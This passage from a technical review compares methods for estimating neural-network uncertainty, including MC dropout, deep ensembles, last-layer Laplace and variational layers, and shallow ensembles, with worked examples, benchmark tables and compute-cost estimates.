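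The weak point of this argument is the dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that any sensible approximation to a Bayesian distribution has to depend on the data, but users often choose the rate without reference to it. For example, suppose a network has 100 hidden units that all output 1, and it has to learn the constant 10.

- At a dropout rate of 0.5, about 50 units are on in each pass, so training settles on weights of about 0.2. The number of active units varies with a standard deviation of 5, and the prediction therefore varies with a standard deviation of 1.
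- At a rate of 0.1, about 90 units are on, the weights are about 0.11, and the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.33.

Neither figure depends on the size of the training set. With ten million examples instead of ten, the network would estimate the constant almost exactly, but the spread would be the same. Ian Osband raised this objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus uncertainty in deep learning*. Users can tune the dropout rate on held-out data, but Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the rate also controls how strongly dropout regularises the network, so the rate that gives the best accuracy may be wrong for estimating uncertainty.

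### Splitting the variance by features

The law of total variance makes it possible to compare the three methods directly. Let φ stand for the body that a training run happens to produce, and ŷ for the prediction. Then

Var(ŷ) = E[ Var(ŷ | φ) ] + Var( E[ŷ | φ] ).

The total variance is the average variance given the features, plus the variance caused by different features. Suppose training produces one of three bodies with equal probability. For one glass tower, the three networks predict 10, 12 and 14, and their last-layer variances are 1, 1 and 4. The average variance given the features is 2, the variance caused by different features is 2.67, and the total is 4.67. A user who has only the first network and applies the last-layer formula, with the correct scale factor for that network's features, gets a variance of 1.

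The scale factor makes up part of the shortfall, because users fit it to held-out errors, which include the effect of having trained one body rather than another. The fitted variance can therefore be right on average. It will still be too low for an input whose features are ordinary in this network but for which other bodies would lead to different predictions.

A deep ensemble samples both sources of variance, since every member has its own body and last layer, but it does a poor job of sampling the variance that remains when the features are fixed. With the body fixed, fitting the last layer with squared error and a penalty on large weights has a single solution, so different random starts lead to the same final weights. The members therefore differ mainly in their bodies. This suggests combining the methods by giving each member its own last-layer variance.

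Dropout in the hidden layers also changes the features, but every masked network is a version of the same trained weights. The more separately trained networks differ from masked versions of a single network, the less of the variance between network bodies dropout can recover.

### Different solutions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared image classifiers trained from different random starts with ones sampled around a single trained solution. They sampled the second group by dropout, by moving in random directions from the solution, and by drawing weights from two kinds of Gaussian fitted to the last part of training. They counted how often two networks assigned different classes to the same image, and divided this count by the error rate because less accurate networks have more room to disagree.

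The separately trained networks had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and often disagreed, even though they were about equally accurate. The sampled networks made predictions much like those of the network they came from. Sampling further from that network increased disagreement but reduced accuracy, and none of the four methods combined accuracy and disagreement as well as new random starts did. The gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks. Fort and colleagues did not test the last-layer Gaussian, but it is even more restricted than their four methods because it cannot change the features.

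People often picture this result as a landscape in which height is the training loss and each separately trained network ends up in its own basin. Networks have to separate early in training to reach different basins. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites work by Frankle and colleagues, who found that when copies of a network split after a certain point early in training, a straight line of low loss connects the trained copies, even if they train on the remaining data in different orders. Training one network most of the way and then branching would therefore save computation but lose much of the variety.

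*Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) also gives a Bayesian explanation of why ensembles do well. It describes an ensemble as a Bayesian model whose prior was learned from the data and puts all its probability on weights that fit the training set as well as possible. Standard Bayesian networks start from a vague prior, which also gives probability to many weights that predict badly. Villecroze et al. tried to get the benefit of an ensemble from one network by learning a flexible distribution over its last layer. Their method performed about as well as other methods that need little compute, but worse than ensembles. They attribute the gap to simplifications such as using only the last layer.

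Deep ensembles also did better than dropout in their original tests. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' five-member ensembles had a lower negative log-likelihood than MC dropout on eight of ten regression datasets, although some of the differences were small. The ensembles had a higher root-mean-square error on six of those eight, so better accuracy cannot explain the result. Part of the advantage may come from the ensemble's noise output, which can vary between inputs, whereas the dropout formula adds the same 1/τ for every input. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits received pictures of letters. MC dropout remained highly confident about some of the letters, while the ensemble's uncertainty rose faster as it gained members.

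### Adding last-layer uncertainty to each member

If an ensemble mostly captures the variance between bodies, adding each member's last-layer variance should improve it. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using two image datasets, one dataset of film-review sentences and one of molecules. They trained each model 30 times and formed ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members. They compared plain ensembles with ensembles in which each member also had a distribution over its weights, obtained by methods including the last-layer Laplace approximation.

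The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for the same architecture on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred.

| Members | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, with last-layer Laplace | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, with last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.208 | 1.022 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.151 | 0.154 | 0.799 | 0.813 |
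| 10 | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.770 | 0.792 |
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.755 | 0.779 |

Last-layer uncertainty helped a single network, made little difference to a pair and harmed ensembles of five or more. Adding a second network helped far more than the Laplace approximation did, partly because it raised accuracy. On the sentences and molecules, though, adding last-layer uncertainty to a large ensemble changed almost nothing. The other methods for adding uncertainty around each member followed broadly the same pattern, except for dropout. Ensembles of dropout networks beat plain ensembles on the sentences and molecules, even with 20 members. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks were simply better regularised.

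The variance given the features may still be above zero despite this result. Jordahn and colleagues tuned the width of each member's weight distribution on validation data as if that member would be used alone. A single network's variance has to cover all of its error, including the part that comes from having one body rather than another. The ensemble then adds the disagreement between bodies, so it counts that part twice. The calibration scores fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace approximation reduced the expected calibration error of a single network from 0.066 to 0.025 but raised that of a 20-member ensemble from 0.049 to 0.082. Shrinking the members' last-layer covariances also improved the ensembles' log-likelihood.

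Jordahn and colleagues mention other possible causes, including that the approximation is Gaussian and that it leaves out the earlier layers. They recommend tuning the ensemble members jointly in future work. For now, they suggest last-layer uncertainty when memory allows only a few networks, and a plain ensemble otherwise.

### Better predictions, and the larger-network objection

The predictions of an ensemble's members have a variance that can be used to estimate uncertainty, and averaging them also improves accuracy. On ImageNet, a dataset of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then 0.79, so most of the gain on both measures came from the first five networks.

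For some scores, averaging the members' predictions improves on their average score by exactly the amount the members disagree. One such score is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose two members give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. Their Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.08, which average 0.20. The ensemble's probability is 0.7 and its score is 0.18. The difference of 0.02 is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the two classes.

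Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, base an objection on this identity. If disagreement measures how much averaging would improve the prediction, it may mean that the individual networks are too small, and one larger network might provide the same improvement. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into the disagreement between members and the average uncertainty in each member's own probabilities. They tested 13 ensembles, each with five image classifiers, on familiar images and on images that came from other sources or were artificially damaged.

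The members disagreed more about the unfamiliar images, as earlier work had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally unsure on average, the disagreement was nearly the same, with differences that were either a few percentage points or statistically insignificant. Disagreement therefore added little to the members' own probabilities as a way to detect unfamiliar images. In a second test, one wider network achieved about the same Brier score as an ensemble of four smaller ones, and both improved on a single small network for largely the same images.

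This is good evidence against the view that only an ensemble can detect disagreement, but it covers a limited setting. The unfamiliar images all belonged to the training classes, so the tests do not cover entirely new kinds of object. The argument also depends on classifiers, whose probabilities already express some uncertainty. A regression network trained on squared error outputs only a number, and making it larger does not make it output a variance. Someone with a finished network would also have to train the larger one from scratch. Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble is a convenient way to improve on its individual members.

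Calibration also accounts for some of the advantage of ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Rahaman and Thiery (2021) found this advantage shrinks once the individual members are properly calibrated. Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, because ensembles have repeatedly outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks.

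### How the uncertainty falls with more data

In the last-layer formula with fixed features, FᵀF grows in proportion to the number of training examples N, so the variance eventually falls as 1/N. No comparable theorem covers deep networks whose features also change.

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured the decline instead, in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. For classifiers, they define epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69, each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.33, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.37. If both members give that class a probability of 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

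With both deep ensembles and MC dropout, this quantity usually followed a power law: it was proportional to N raised to a negative exponent. The exponent varied unpredictably with the architecture and training settings. Many of the image experiments used only four training-set sizes, from a quarter of the data to all of it, and almost any smooth decline looks like a power law over such a short range. A test on a simple artificial dataset is more convincing, because the quantity followed the law from 100 examples to a million when measured in a small network with a more exact Bayesian method.

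Dropout uncertainty fell in most of these tests even though the rate stayed fixed at values such as 0.2 or 0.5. This can be consistent with Osband's objection, which concerns the spread of the network's raw output, because Rosso and colleagues measured uncertainty in the probabilities. For two classes, they show that the variance of a probability π is roughly [π(1 − π)]² times the variance of the logit. If more data raises π from 0.9 to 0.99, the variance of the probability falls about 80-fold even if the dropout masks change the logit as much as before. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect more confident predictions rather than a narrower distribution over the weights. This effect does not occur in a regression network, which does not convert its output to a probability.

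In some cases, epistemic uncertainty did not fall as the dataset grew. It rose when Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours wide, flat basins. They suggest that flat basins leave room for a wider variety of functions. They also fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, and applied a Laplace approximation to the small set of weights added for fine-tuning. The uncertainty stayed constant however much fine-tuning data they used, probably because the model had already learned from far more text during pretraining.

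## The case for training the network to report uncertainty

Deep ensembles and MC dropout are meant to capture extra uncertainty by changing the body of the network. Other methods keep a single body but include uncertainty in the training loss. The argument for them is that nothing in ordinary training on squared error makes the body preserve information about how large its errors will be.

Suppose brick houses and glass towers need the same amount of heat on average, but a network's errors have a variance of 1 for houses and 9 for towers. The network body can map both to the same features without increasing squared error. The last-layer variance depends only on the features, so it would then be the same for both, whatever the ridge term or scale factor. The Gaussian likelihood rewards distinguishing them. With equal numbers of each building, the correct variances give a lower NLL than a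 shared variance of 5.

The drawback is that the method is no longer post hoc. Someone with a finished network has to train it again, which takes computing time and access to the training data, and the new network makes different predictions. (Other methods retrain the body under constraints meant to keep unfamiliar inputs apart.)

### Variational Bayesian last layers

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, learn a Gaussian over the final weights at the same time as the body. Its mean w̄ and covariance S are trainable numbers, like the network's other weights. The loss comes from variational inference, the approach behind MC dropout. For N training examples and noise variance β, training maximises

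(1/N) Σ [ log p(yₙ | w̄ᵀfₙ, β) − fₙᵀSfₙ/(2β) ] − (1/N) KL(q ‖ prior),

where p is the Gaussian density and q is the learned Gaussian over the weights. The first term is the usual log-likelihood. The second arises because the squared error, averaged over the uncertain weights, is (y − w̄ᵀf)² + fᵀSf. This average has an exact formula, so training needs no random sampling of weights. The KL term keeps S from shrinking to zero. Together, the terms give a lower bound on the average log-probability of the training outcomes under the Bayesian model.

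If the features are frozen, the S that maximises this expression is β(FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹, the same covariance that linear regression gives. In regression, the method is therefore new mainly in its effect on the body, and it is not clear that this effect helps. In the earlier example with 100 training inputs at features (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), if β = 1, the second term gives a penalty of 0.005 for each common input and 0.25 for the rare one. Training can reduce the larger penalty by moving the rare input's features towards those of the common inputs, which would hide its rarity. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that joint training might make the weight distribution too narrow, but report that the randomness of small training batches prevented this in practice.

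The loss is a sum over examples, so it works with small batches. Earlier methods that maximised the exact Bayesian likelihood needed the whole training set for every step. The number of operations needed to compute fᵀSf is proportional to the square of the number of features. On an image classifier, this made each training batch 5.2% slower.

For classifiers the bound is looser. If the logits zₖ have means mₖ and variances vₖ, the loss replaces the average of log Σ exp(zₖ) with log Σ exp(mₖ + vₖ/2), which is larger. For example, two classes might have mean logits of 2 and 0, each with a variance of 2. If the first class is correct, the true average loss is about 0.36, but the bound is 1.13. Training on the bound therefore penalises uncertainty in the logits more than training on the exact loss would.

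The table shows results for the same image-classifier architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | CIFAR-10, NLL | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-100, NLL | CIFAR-100, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.183 | 0.028 | 0.941 | 0.107 |
| Post hoc last-layer Laplace | 0.133 | 0.010 | 1.048 | 0.210 |
| Variational last layer, frozen body | 0.176 | 0.024 | 0.831 | 0.063 |
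| Variational last layer, trained with body | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.913 | 0.040 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.124 | 0.011 | 0.674 | 0.041 |

These results give little support to the idea that the body of the network must be trained for uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the post hoc Laplace approximation beat both variational versions. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace approximation did worse than the standard network, but the variational layer had a better NLL when trained on a frozen body than when trained together with it.

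In regression, Harrison and colleagues compared training a Bayesian last layer jointly with the rest of the network against fitting one to the frozen features of an ordinary network. Joint training had the better NLL on four of six benchmarks, with by far the largest gain on the smallest dataset, Yacht (1.29 against 5.14). Deep ensembles beat joint training on all six.

### Shallow ensembles

A shallow ensemble represents uncertainty with several final layers, or heads, instead of a covariance matrix. Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, train all the heads jointly on the Gaussian NLL. The prediction is the mean of the heads' outputs, and σ² is their sample variance. Suppose three heads predict 19, 20 and 21, and the outcome is 23. The variance is 1 and the NLL is 5.42. If the heads moved apart to 17, 20 and 23, the mean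 would stay the same, but the variance would rise to 9 and the NLL would fall to 2.52. Training therefore pushes the heads apart where errors are large, and the body learns features that allow this.

The heads are linear, so the variance of their predictions equals fᵀCf, where C is the sample covariance of the heads' weights. This has the same form as the last-layer variance, but training fits C to the observed errors, while the post hoc method computes its matrix from FᵀF. With K heads, C has rank at most K − 1. For example, 32 heads on 64 features leave at least 33 directions in which the variance is zero, however far a new input lies along them.

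The loss compares the heads' spread with the whole error, which includes noise, so the spread includes noise too and may not fall towards zero as the training set grows. Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025) describe the spread in *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles* as capturing both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

On ten regression benchmarks, Kellner and Ceriotti found that a network with 64 heads on one shared body performed about as well as a five-member deep ensemble. Five separate networks trained on squared error did much worse, even with a fitted scale factor. When five members were trained jointly on the likelihood, giving each its own body did not improve the results. This suggests that the loss mattered more than having separate bodies. However, these networks had only one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, so their bodies had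 little room to differ.

### Scoring against a constant error

Kellner and Ceriotti also introduced the relative log-likelihood (RLL), which compares an uncertainty estimate with two others that use the same predictions:

RLL = 100% × (NLL − NLL_constant) / (NLL_oracle − NLL_constant).

The constant estimate gives every input a standard deviation equal to the root-mean-square error. The oracle gives each input a standard deviation equal to the actual error on that input. An RLL of 0% therefore means that an uncertainty estimate is no better than the constant one, and a negative RLL means that it is worse. RLL depends less on accuracy than the raw NLL does.

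A score of 100% is unattainable in practice because it would require knowing the size of every error in advance. In the houses and towers example, with normally distributed errors, the correct variances score only 29%. If all errors had the same variance, the correct estimate would score 0%. The RLL is therefore useful for comparing methods on one dataset, but a higher score on another dataset may only mean that the error variance differs more between inputs there.

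### Learned features against the post hoc variance

The post hoc method's sampled last layers and a shallow ensemble both consist of a set of heads on a shared body. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* examines whether they also represent the same uncertainty. If a shallow ensemble approximates samples from the last-layer Laplace Gaussian, the two should score about the same.

The researchers trained networks to predict the energies of atomic structures and the forces on the atoms. They used five datasets: a small peptide, liquid water, barium titanate, an ionic liquid called BMIM, and amorphous carbon. They trained the network for the post hoc variance on squared error, and the shallow ensemble on the likelihood for energies and squared error for forces. They fitted a scale factor on validation data for both and averaged the results over three training runs.

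They also sampled heads from the post hoc Gaussian and fine-tuned them on the energy likelihood, either alone or with the body. The table gives the RLL for energies, in percent.

| Dataset | Post hoc variance | Heads fine-tuned | Whole network fine-tuned | Shallow ensemble from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptide | −1.5 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Water | 22.5 | 28.6 | 34.9 | 49.8 |
| Barium titanate | 41.5 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 73.8 |
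| Ionic liquid | −77.5 | −137.6 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Carbon | −16.4 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 31.7 |

The shallow ensemble scored higher than the post hoc variance on all five datasets, so it is not equivalent to sampling from the same Gaussian. The post hoc variance scored worse than a constant variance on three of them.

The ionic liquid is the clearest example of a problem in the features. On its test structures with unusually low density, the network's energy errors exceeded 50 meV per atom, but the post hoc variance stayed low. Fine-tuning the heads made the score worse, while fine-tuning the whole network raised it to the shallow ensemble's level. The researchers attribute this to feature collapse, in which the body maps these structures to nearly the same features as ordinary ones, so no final layer can distinguish them.

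Even with likelihood training, both methods overestimated the errors on the original ionic liquid dataset, where the test structures differed systematically from the training structures. The researchers reshuffled the data to remove this difference, and the table uses the reshuffled version. The ionic liquid is the only dataset on which fine-tuning the whole network matched training from scratch, and on barium titanate fine-tuning was harmful.

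### Forces need their own term in the loss

A network trained to report the uncertainty of its energies does not automatically report the uncertainty of its forces. The next table gives the RLL for forces, in percent. Every column uses a separate scale factor for forces, and the post hoc variance includes the curvature of the force loss.

| Dataset | Post hoc variance | Shallow ensemble, energy likelihood | Shallow ensemble, energy and force likelihoods |
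|---|---|---|---|
| Peptide | 10.8 | 11.2 | 36.8 |
| Water | 23.6 | 15.9 | 43.8 |
| Barium titanate | 28.0 | 45.1 | 69.3 |
| Ionic liquid | −39.8 | −41.6 | 59.6 |
| Carbon | −3.2 | −9.4 | 5.4 |

The shallow ensemble did better than the post hoc variance on two datasets and worse on three when the likelihood included only energies. It did better on all five when the likelihood also included forces. The barium titanate comparison overstates how well the post hoc variance did, because the table shows only its one successful training run out of three. The other two scored −37.9% and −104.7%.

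In the ionic liquid, the post hoc variance was too low for boron and fluorine atoms but about right for the others. The method uses one covariance matrix for all atoms, but the curvature for fluorine alone looked very different from the total. A single scale factor cannot correct this, because raising the variance for fluorine would also raise it for carbon.

A further test on this dataset separates the effect of the features from that of the heads. The researchers computed the post hoc variance using features from the body of a shallow ensemble trained on both likelihoods. The force RLL was 29.2%, compared with −39.8% on the ordinary body and 59.6% for the shallow ensemble itself. Better features therefore account for much of the improvement, and heads fitted to the errors account for the rest.

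### The effect on accuracy

Likelihood training can make predictions worse. The NLL divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so an example with a variance of 9 affects the prediction a ninth as strongly as one with the same error and a variance of 1. The network can reduce its loss on a difficult example by raising the variance instead of improving the prediction.

In *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, training with the energy likelihood left energy errors mostly unchanged but raised the average force error from 42.2 to 67.7 meV/Å on the peptide and from 6.6 to 13.9 meV/Å on barium titanate. Adding the force likelihood lowered these to 40.2 and 7.4 meV/Å, but energy errors then rose on four of the five datasets, such as from 1.2 to 2.0 meV per atom for water. The researchers do not consider the overall effect on accuracy significant, but a user who mainly needs energies might.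 Variational last layers can also reduce accuracy. On the Energy benchmark, Harrison and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.87 with joint training, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary network.

Dividing by the variance can also make training unstable. If the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.01, the same error produces a gradient 100 times as large. Harrison and colleagues had to cap the gradients to keep the later stages of training stable, especially in regression.

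### Fine-tuning an existing network

Training a shallow ensemble on the force likelihood is slow because every head needs its own force calculation. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* therefore tests a shortcut that gives an already trained network 32 heads and fine-tunes it on both likelihoods.

When the body stayed frozen, the way the heads were made mattered. Heads made by adding random noise of the same scale to all the trained weights scored below zero on every dataset, and fine-tuning them barely helped. Heads sampled from the post hoc Gaussian started out better and generally improved with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mostly changed the size of their spread and kept its directions, so the post hoc covariance already captured the directions that matter. When the researchers fine-tuned the body as well, the choice of heads made much less difference, and nearly all the scores were positive.

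The paper reports saving up to 96% of the training time, compared with training from scratch on both likelihoods. Its detailed timings are for ensembles first trained on the energy likelihood, not for those sampled from the post hoc Gaussian. With a small network, there was no saving on the 42-atom peptide, but almost 90% on the ionic liquid, which has 300 atoms per structure. With a larger network, the saving was over 80% on three datasets, but those timings are for fine-tuning only the heads, which gave less reliable uncertainties than fine-tuning the whole network. For people who already have a network that took a lot of computation to train, the paper recommends sampling heads from the post hoc Gaussian and then fine-tuning the whole network. This still needs training data and changes the predictions, but it avoids training from scratch.

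A compromise is to leave the large network frozen and train only a small uncertainty model on its features. Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, did this with shallow ensembles on two large pretrained networks for materials. On familiar structures, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error reached 0.64. They then tested the ensembles, without further training, on seven datasets of molecules binding to surfaces. With features from the network pretrained on less data, the correlation was negative on four of the seven. With the other network's features and a larger training set for the ensemble, it was negative on only one. Changing only the features also improved the ranking. The better features came from more varied pretraining data, so it is possible to get them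 without a likelihood loss. The sizes of the uncertainties still matched the errors poorly on these datasets.

### Heads that learn the same function

Heads on a shared body can converge to nearly the same function, which leaves almost no disagreement to measure. This is especially likely in classifiers, because each head usually has its own cross-entropy loss and all these losses push the heads toward the same weights. Training on a Gaussian likelihood that uses the heads' mean and variance helps somewhat, because a variance near zero gives a very high loss wherever the mean is wrong. It helps less if the network fits its training data almost perfectly, because a very small spread then lowers the loss.

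Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, try to prevent this collapse in classifiers. One existing remedy makes the heads' weight vectors perpendicular, but different weights can still produce similar predictions. Their method gives each of the K heads a short list of D internal activations and adds the penalty

(1/KD) ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²,

where each row of Z holds all the heads' activations for one of N inputs, after subtracting their averages. The penalty is zero when the activations are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so it pushes the heads to respond differently to the same data.

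On a small image classifier with ten heads, a penalty that forced the heads to disagree raised the variance among their predictions to 0.0093, from 0.00005 with perpendicular weights. A deep ensemble of ten networks had a variance of 0.022. The ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.090, a little under halfway to the ensemble's 0.035. But the AUROC for detecting images from classes left out of training also fell, from 0.644 to 0.591. On a stronger network, the penalty improved detection of similar but unfamiliar images from 0.843 to 0.858. Forcing heads to disagree is not enough, because the disagreement also has to be larger on unfamiliar inputs, and that seems to depend on good features.

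Training the body along with the heads can counteract the penalty. On handwritten digits, the average variance among the heads was 0.0007 with a frozen body, though it differed widely between runs, and 0.00006 with a jointly trained one. Joint training still improved detection of unfamiliar digits from 0.944 to 0.969, but it raised the ECE from 0.010 to 0.061.

### The limits of a Gaussian last layer

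With a variational last layer, as with the post hoc variance, the uncertainty in the prediction, or in a classifier's logit, is always a symmetric bell curve, because the output is a weighted sum with Gaussian weights. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, argue that this is too limited for problems with rare, extreme outcomes. They make a layer of ReLU units uncertain and follow it with fixed output weights, which allows skewed distributions and heavier tails.

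Their method calculates the output distribution exactly, without sampling. It uses characteristic functions, which are Fourier transforms of probability densities. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their individual ones, so the contributions of the ReLU units are easy to combine. The calculation assumes that the units' uncertainties are independent, which Thompson and colleagues call its greatest limitation.

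On French motor insurance claims, a few of which are far larger than the rest, the method's NLL was better than that of a variational last layer by a median of 0.115 per claim. For a driver with a poor record, another method that assumes Gaussian outputs gave a probability of a claim above €80,000 that was about 10⁸ times lower than the exact calculation for the fitted model.

The advantage was less consistent on standard benchmarks. In regression, the variational last layer had the worst average NLL rank of eight methods, and deep ensembles had the best. Training problems may explain part of the variational layer's poor rank, since its NLL on the Power benchmark was 4.17, while Harrison and colleagues had reported 2.73. For classifiers with a frozen body, the new layer had an ECE of 3.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.4% for the variational last layer and 29.3% for the post hoc Laplace approximation.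 On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, with 2.5% for the new layer, 1.9% for the variational last layer and 1.3% for the Laplace approximation.

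## What each method costs

In many comparisons so far, deep ensembles or networks trained to estimate uncertainty gave better estimates than the post hoc last-layer variance. The main reason to use the last-layer variance anyway is that it adds little computation, well under 1% for a large regression network with one output. This advantage is much smaller for classifiers with many classes and for networks whose users need the uncertainty of derivatives.

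### The formulas

A forward pass, which runs one input through a network, takes C multiplications. Training also needs a backward pass to compute gradients, which takes about 2C more, so each training example takes about 3C each time it is used. Training one network on n examples for E epochs (passes over the training set) therefore takes about 3EnC multiplications.

Computing the last-layer variance takes one more pass over the training set, without gradients. With D features, adding ffᵀ to the running total takes D² multiplications per example, and inverting the final matrix takes about D³. Each prediction then takes about D² multiplications in addition to the forward pass. In the table, P is the number of weights in one network.

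| Method | Training | Fitting afterwards | Each prediction | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 3EnC | none | C | P |
| Ensemble of N networks | N × 3EnC | none | N × C | N × P |
| Dropout with M passes | 3EnC | none | M × C | P |
| Last-layer variance | 3EnC | n(C + D²) + D³ | C + D² | P + D² |

Bigi and colleagues give typical values of 5 to 30 for N and 10 to 100 for M. Dropout can take less computation than the formula gives, because the layers before the first dropout layer produce the same output in every pass and need to run only once. The table measures total computation, so it doesn't show the time saved by running the members of an ensemble in parallel, which is possible with enough processors.

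### ResNet-50 with a single output

ResNet-50 is a widely used image network with 2,048 features. With a single output, it has about 23.5 million weights. A forward pass on a photograph of the usual size takes about 4 billion multiplications. The last-layer matrix has 4.2 million entries and takes up 17 MB in single precision. Suppose the network trains for 100 epochs on 1.28 million photographs, the size of ImageNet.

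| Method | Training and fitting, in forward passes over the training set | Multiplications per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 300 | 4 billion | 94 MB |
| Ensemble of 5 | 1,500 | 20 billion | 470 MB |
| Dropout with 10 passes | 300 | 40 billion | 94 MB |
| Last-layer variance | 301 | 4.004 billion | 111 MB |

Computing the last-layer variance adds about 0.1% to the compute for a prediction. Inverting the matrix takes about as much compute as two predictions, so trying a dozen ridge terms adds very little. MC dropout uses less compute at first because it needs no fitting, but it requires nine extra forward passes for every prediction. After about 142,000 predictions, the last-layer method uses less compute in total.

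The extra computation takes a larger share of training time for small networks. *CLAPS* (2025), which uses a last-layer variance to build prediction intervals, reports timings for a network with 128 features and about 13,000 weights. Training took 0.56 seconds, computing the covariance took 7 milliseconds, and computing each variance took 1.5 microseconds. A selection step, presumably to choose settings such as the ridge term, took another 55 milliseconds, about a tenth of the training time.

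### Classifiers with many classes

With 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 has about 2 million weights in its final layer. The exact covariance matrix of those weights has about 4 × 10¹² entries and would take up 17 terabytes. Inverting that matrix would take over five times as many multiplications as training the network for 100 epochs.

Classifiers therefore need an approximation. The Kronecker-factored approximation described earlier would store about 5 million numbers here, and keeping only the diagonal would store about 2 million. Wilson and colleagues instead sample final layers without forming the matrix. They start several copies of the final layer at random weights around the trained ones, then train each copy by gradient descent to reproduce the original network's outputs on the training data. Training removes the random variation in directions that the data constrain and leaves it in the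 others. This usually takes several passes over the training set instead of one.

Sampling can also save time when the matrix is small enough to compute. A user can draw final layers from the closed-form Gaussian once and reuse them. With 2,048 features, 32 sampled layers take about 66,000 multiplications per prediction, compared with 4.2 million for the closed form, but sampling adds noise to the variance. Bigi and colleagues also suggest keeping only part of the matrix's eigendecomposition.

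### Measured times

Wilson and colleagues used ResNet-50 classifiers to time their sampler with ten samples, MC dropout with ten passes and an ensemble with ten members. They also timed a sampler for full-network linearisation, which treats all the weights as uncertain, and a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation of the last layer.

| Method | CIFAR-10, time | CIFAR-10, memory | ImageNet, time | ImageNet, memory |
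|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer sampler | 34 s | 10.5 GB | 10 h 44 min | 14.8 GB |
| Full-network sampler | 7 min 36 s | 22.0 GB | 21 h 58 min | 66.1 GB |
| Last-layer Laplace, Kronecker | 58 s | 11.7 GB | not run | not run |
| MC dropout | 1 min 4 s | 11.4 GB | 1 h 25 min | 18.7 GB |
| Deep ensemble | 47 h 50 min | 14.2 GB | not run | not run |

The ensemble's time on CIFAR-10, 47 hours 50 minutes, almost certainly includes training all ten networks. The last-layer sampler's time, 34 seconds, must leave out training the original network, so the 5,000-fold difference between them is not a like-for-like comparison. Training ten networks for 200 epochs on 50,000 images in 47 hours 50 minutes works out at 1.72 milliseconds per image per epoch. The ensemble for SVHN, a dataset of 73,257 house-number images, trained for 50 epochs and took 17 hours 32 minutes, which gives the same rate. At that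 rate, training one CIFAR-10 network would take about 4 hours 47 minutes, so the last-layer method would need about a tenth of the ensemble's time if no network had been trained yet. For someone who already has a trained network, sampling would take 34 seconds, compared with 43 hours to train nine more networks for an ensemble.

On ImageNet the last-layer sampler was much slower than dropout because it went through the training set three times, updating ten final layers of 2 million weights each on every pass. Dropout has nothing to fit, so its 85 minutes were presumably spent on predictions for the test images and would grow with their number. Dropout's variance was also no better than chance at identifying errors on ImageNet. A user might avoid much of the sampler's time by running the earlier layers once, storing the features and training the final layers on those. The features of all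 1.28 million images would take up about 10.5 GB.

Memory use depends on the software as well as the formula. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation used 38.6 GB. Its two matrices need only about 17 MB, so nearly all of that must be working memory. Wilson and colleagues left this method out of their ImageNet experiments because its computing demands were too high.

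The last-layer sampler saves the most compared with its full-network counterpart. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, it took 16 minutes and 21 GB, while the full-network sampler took over two and a half hours and 71 GB. But on a very small image network it was slower, at 123 seconds against 89, partly because it trained for twice as many epochs.

### Forces and other derivatives

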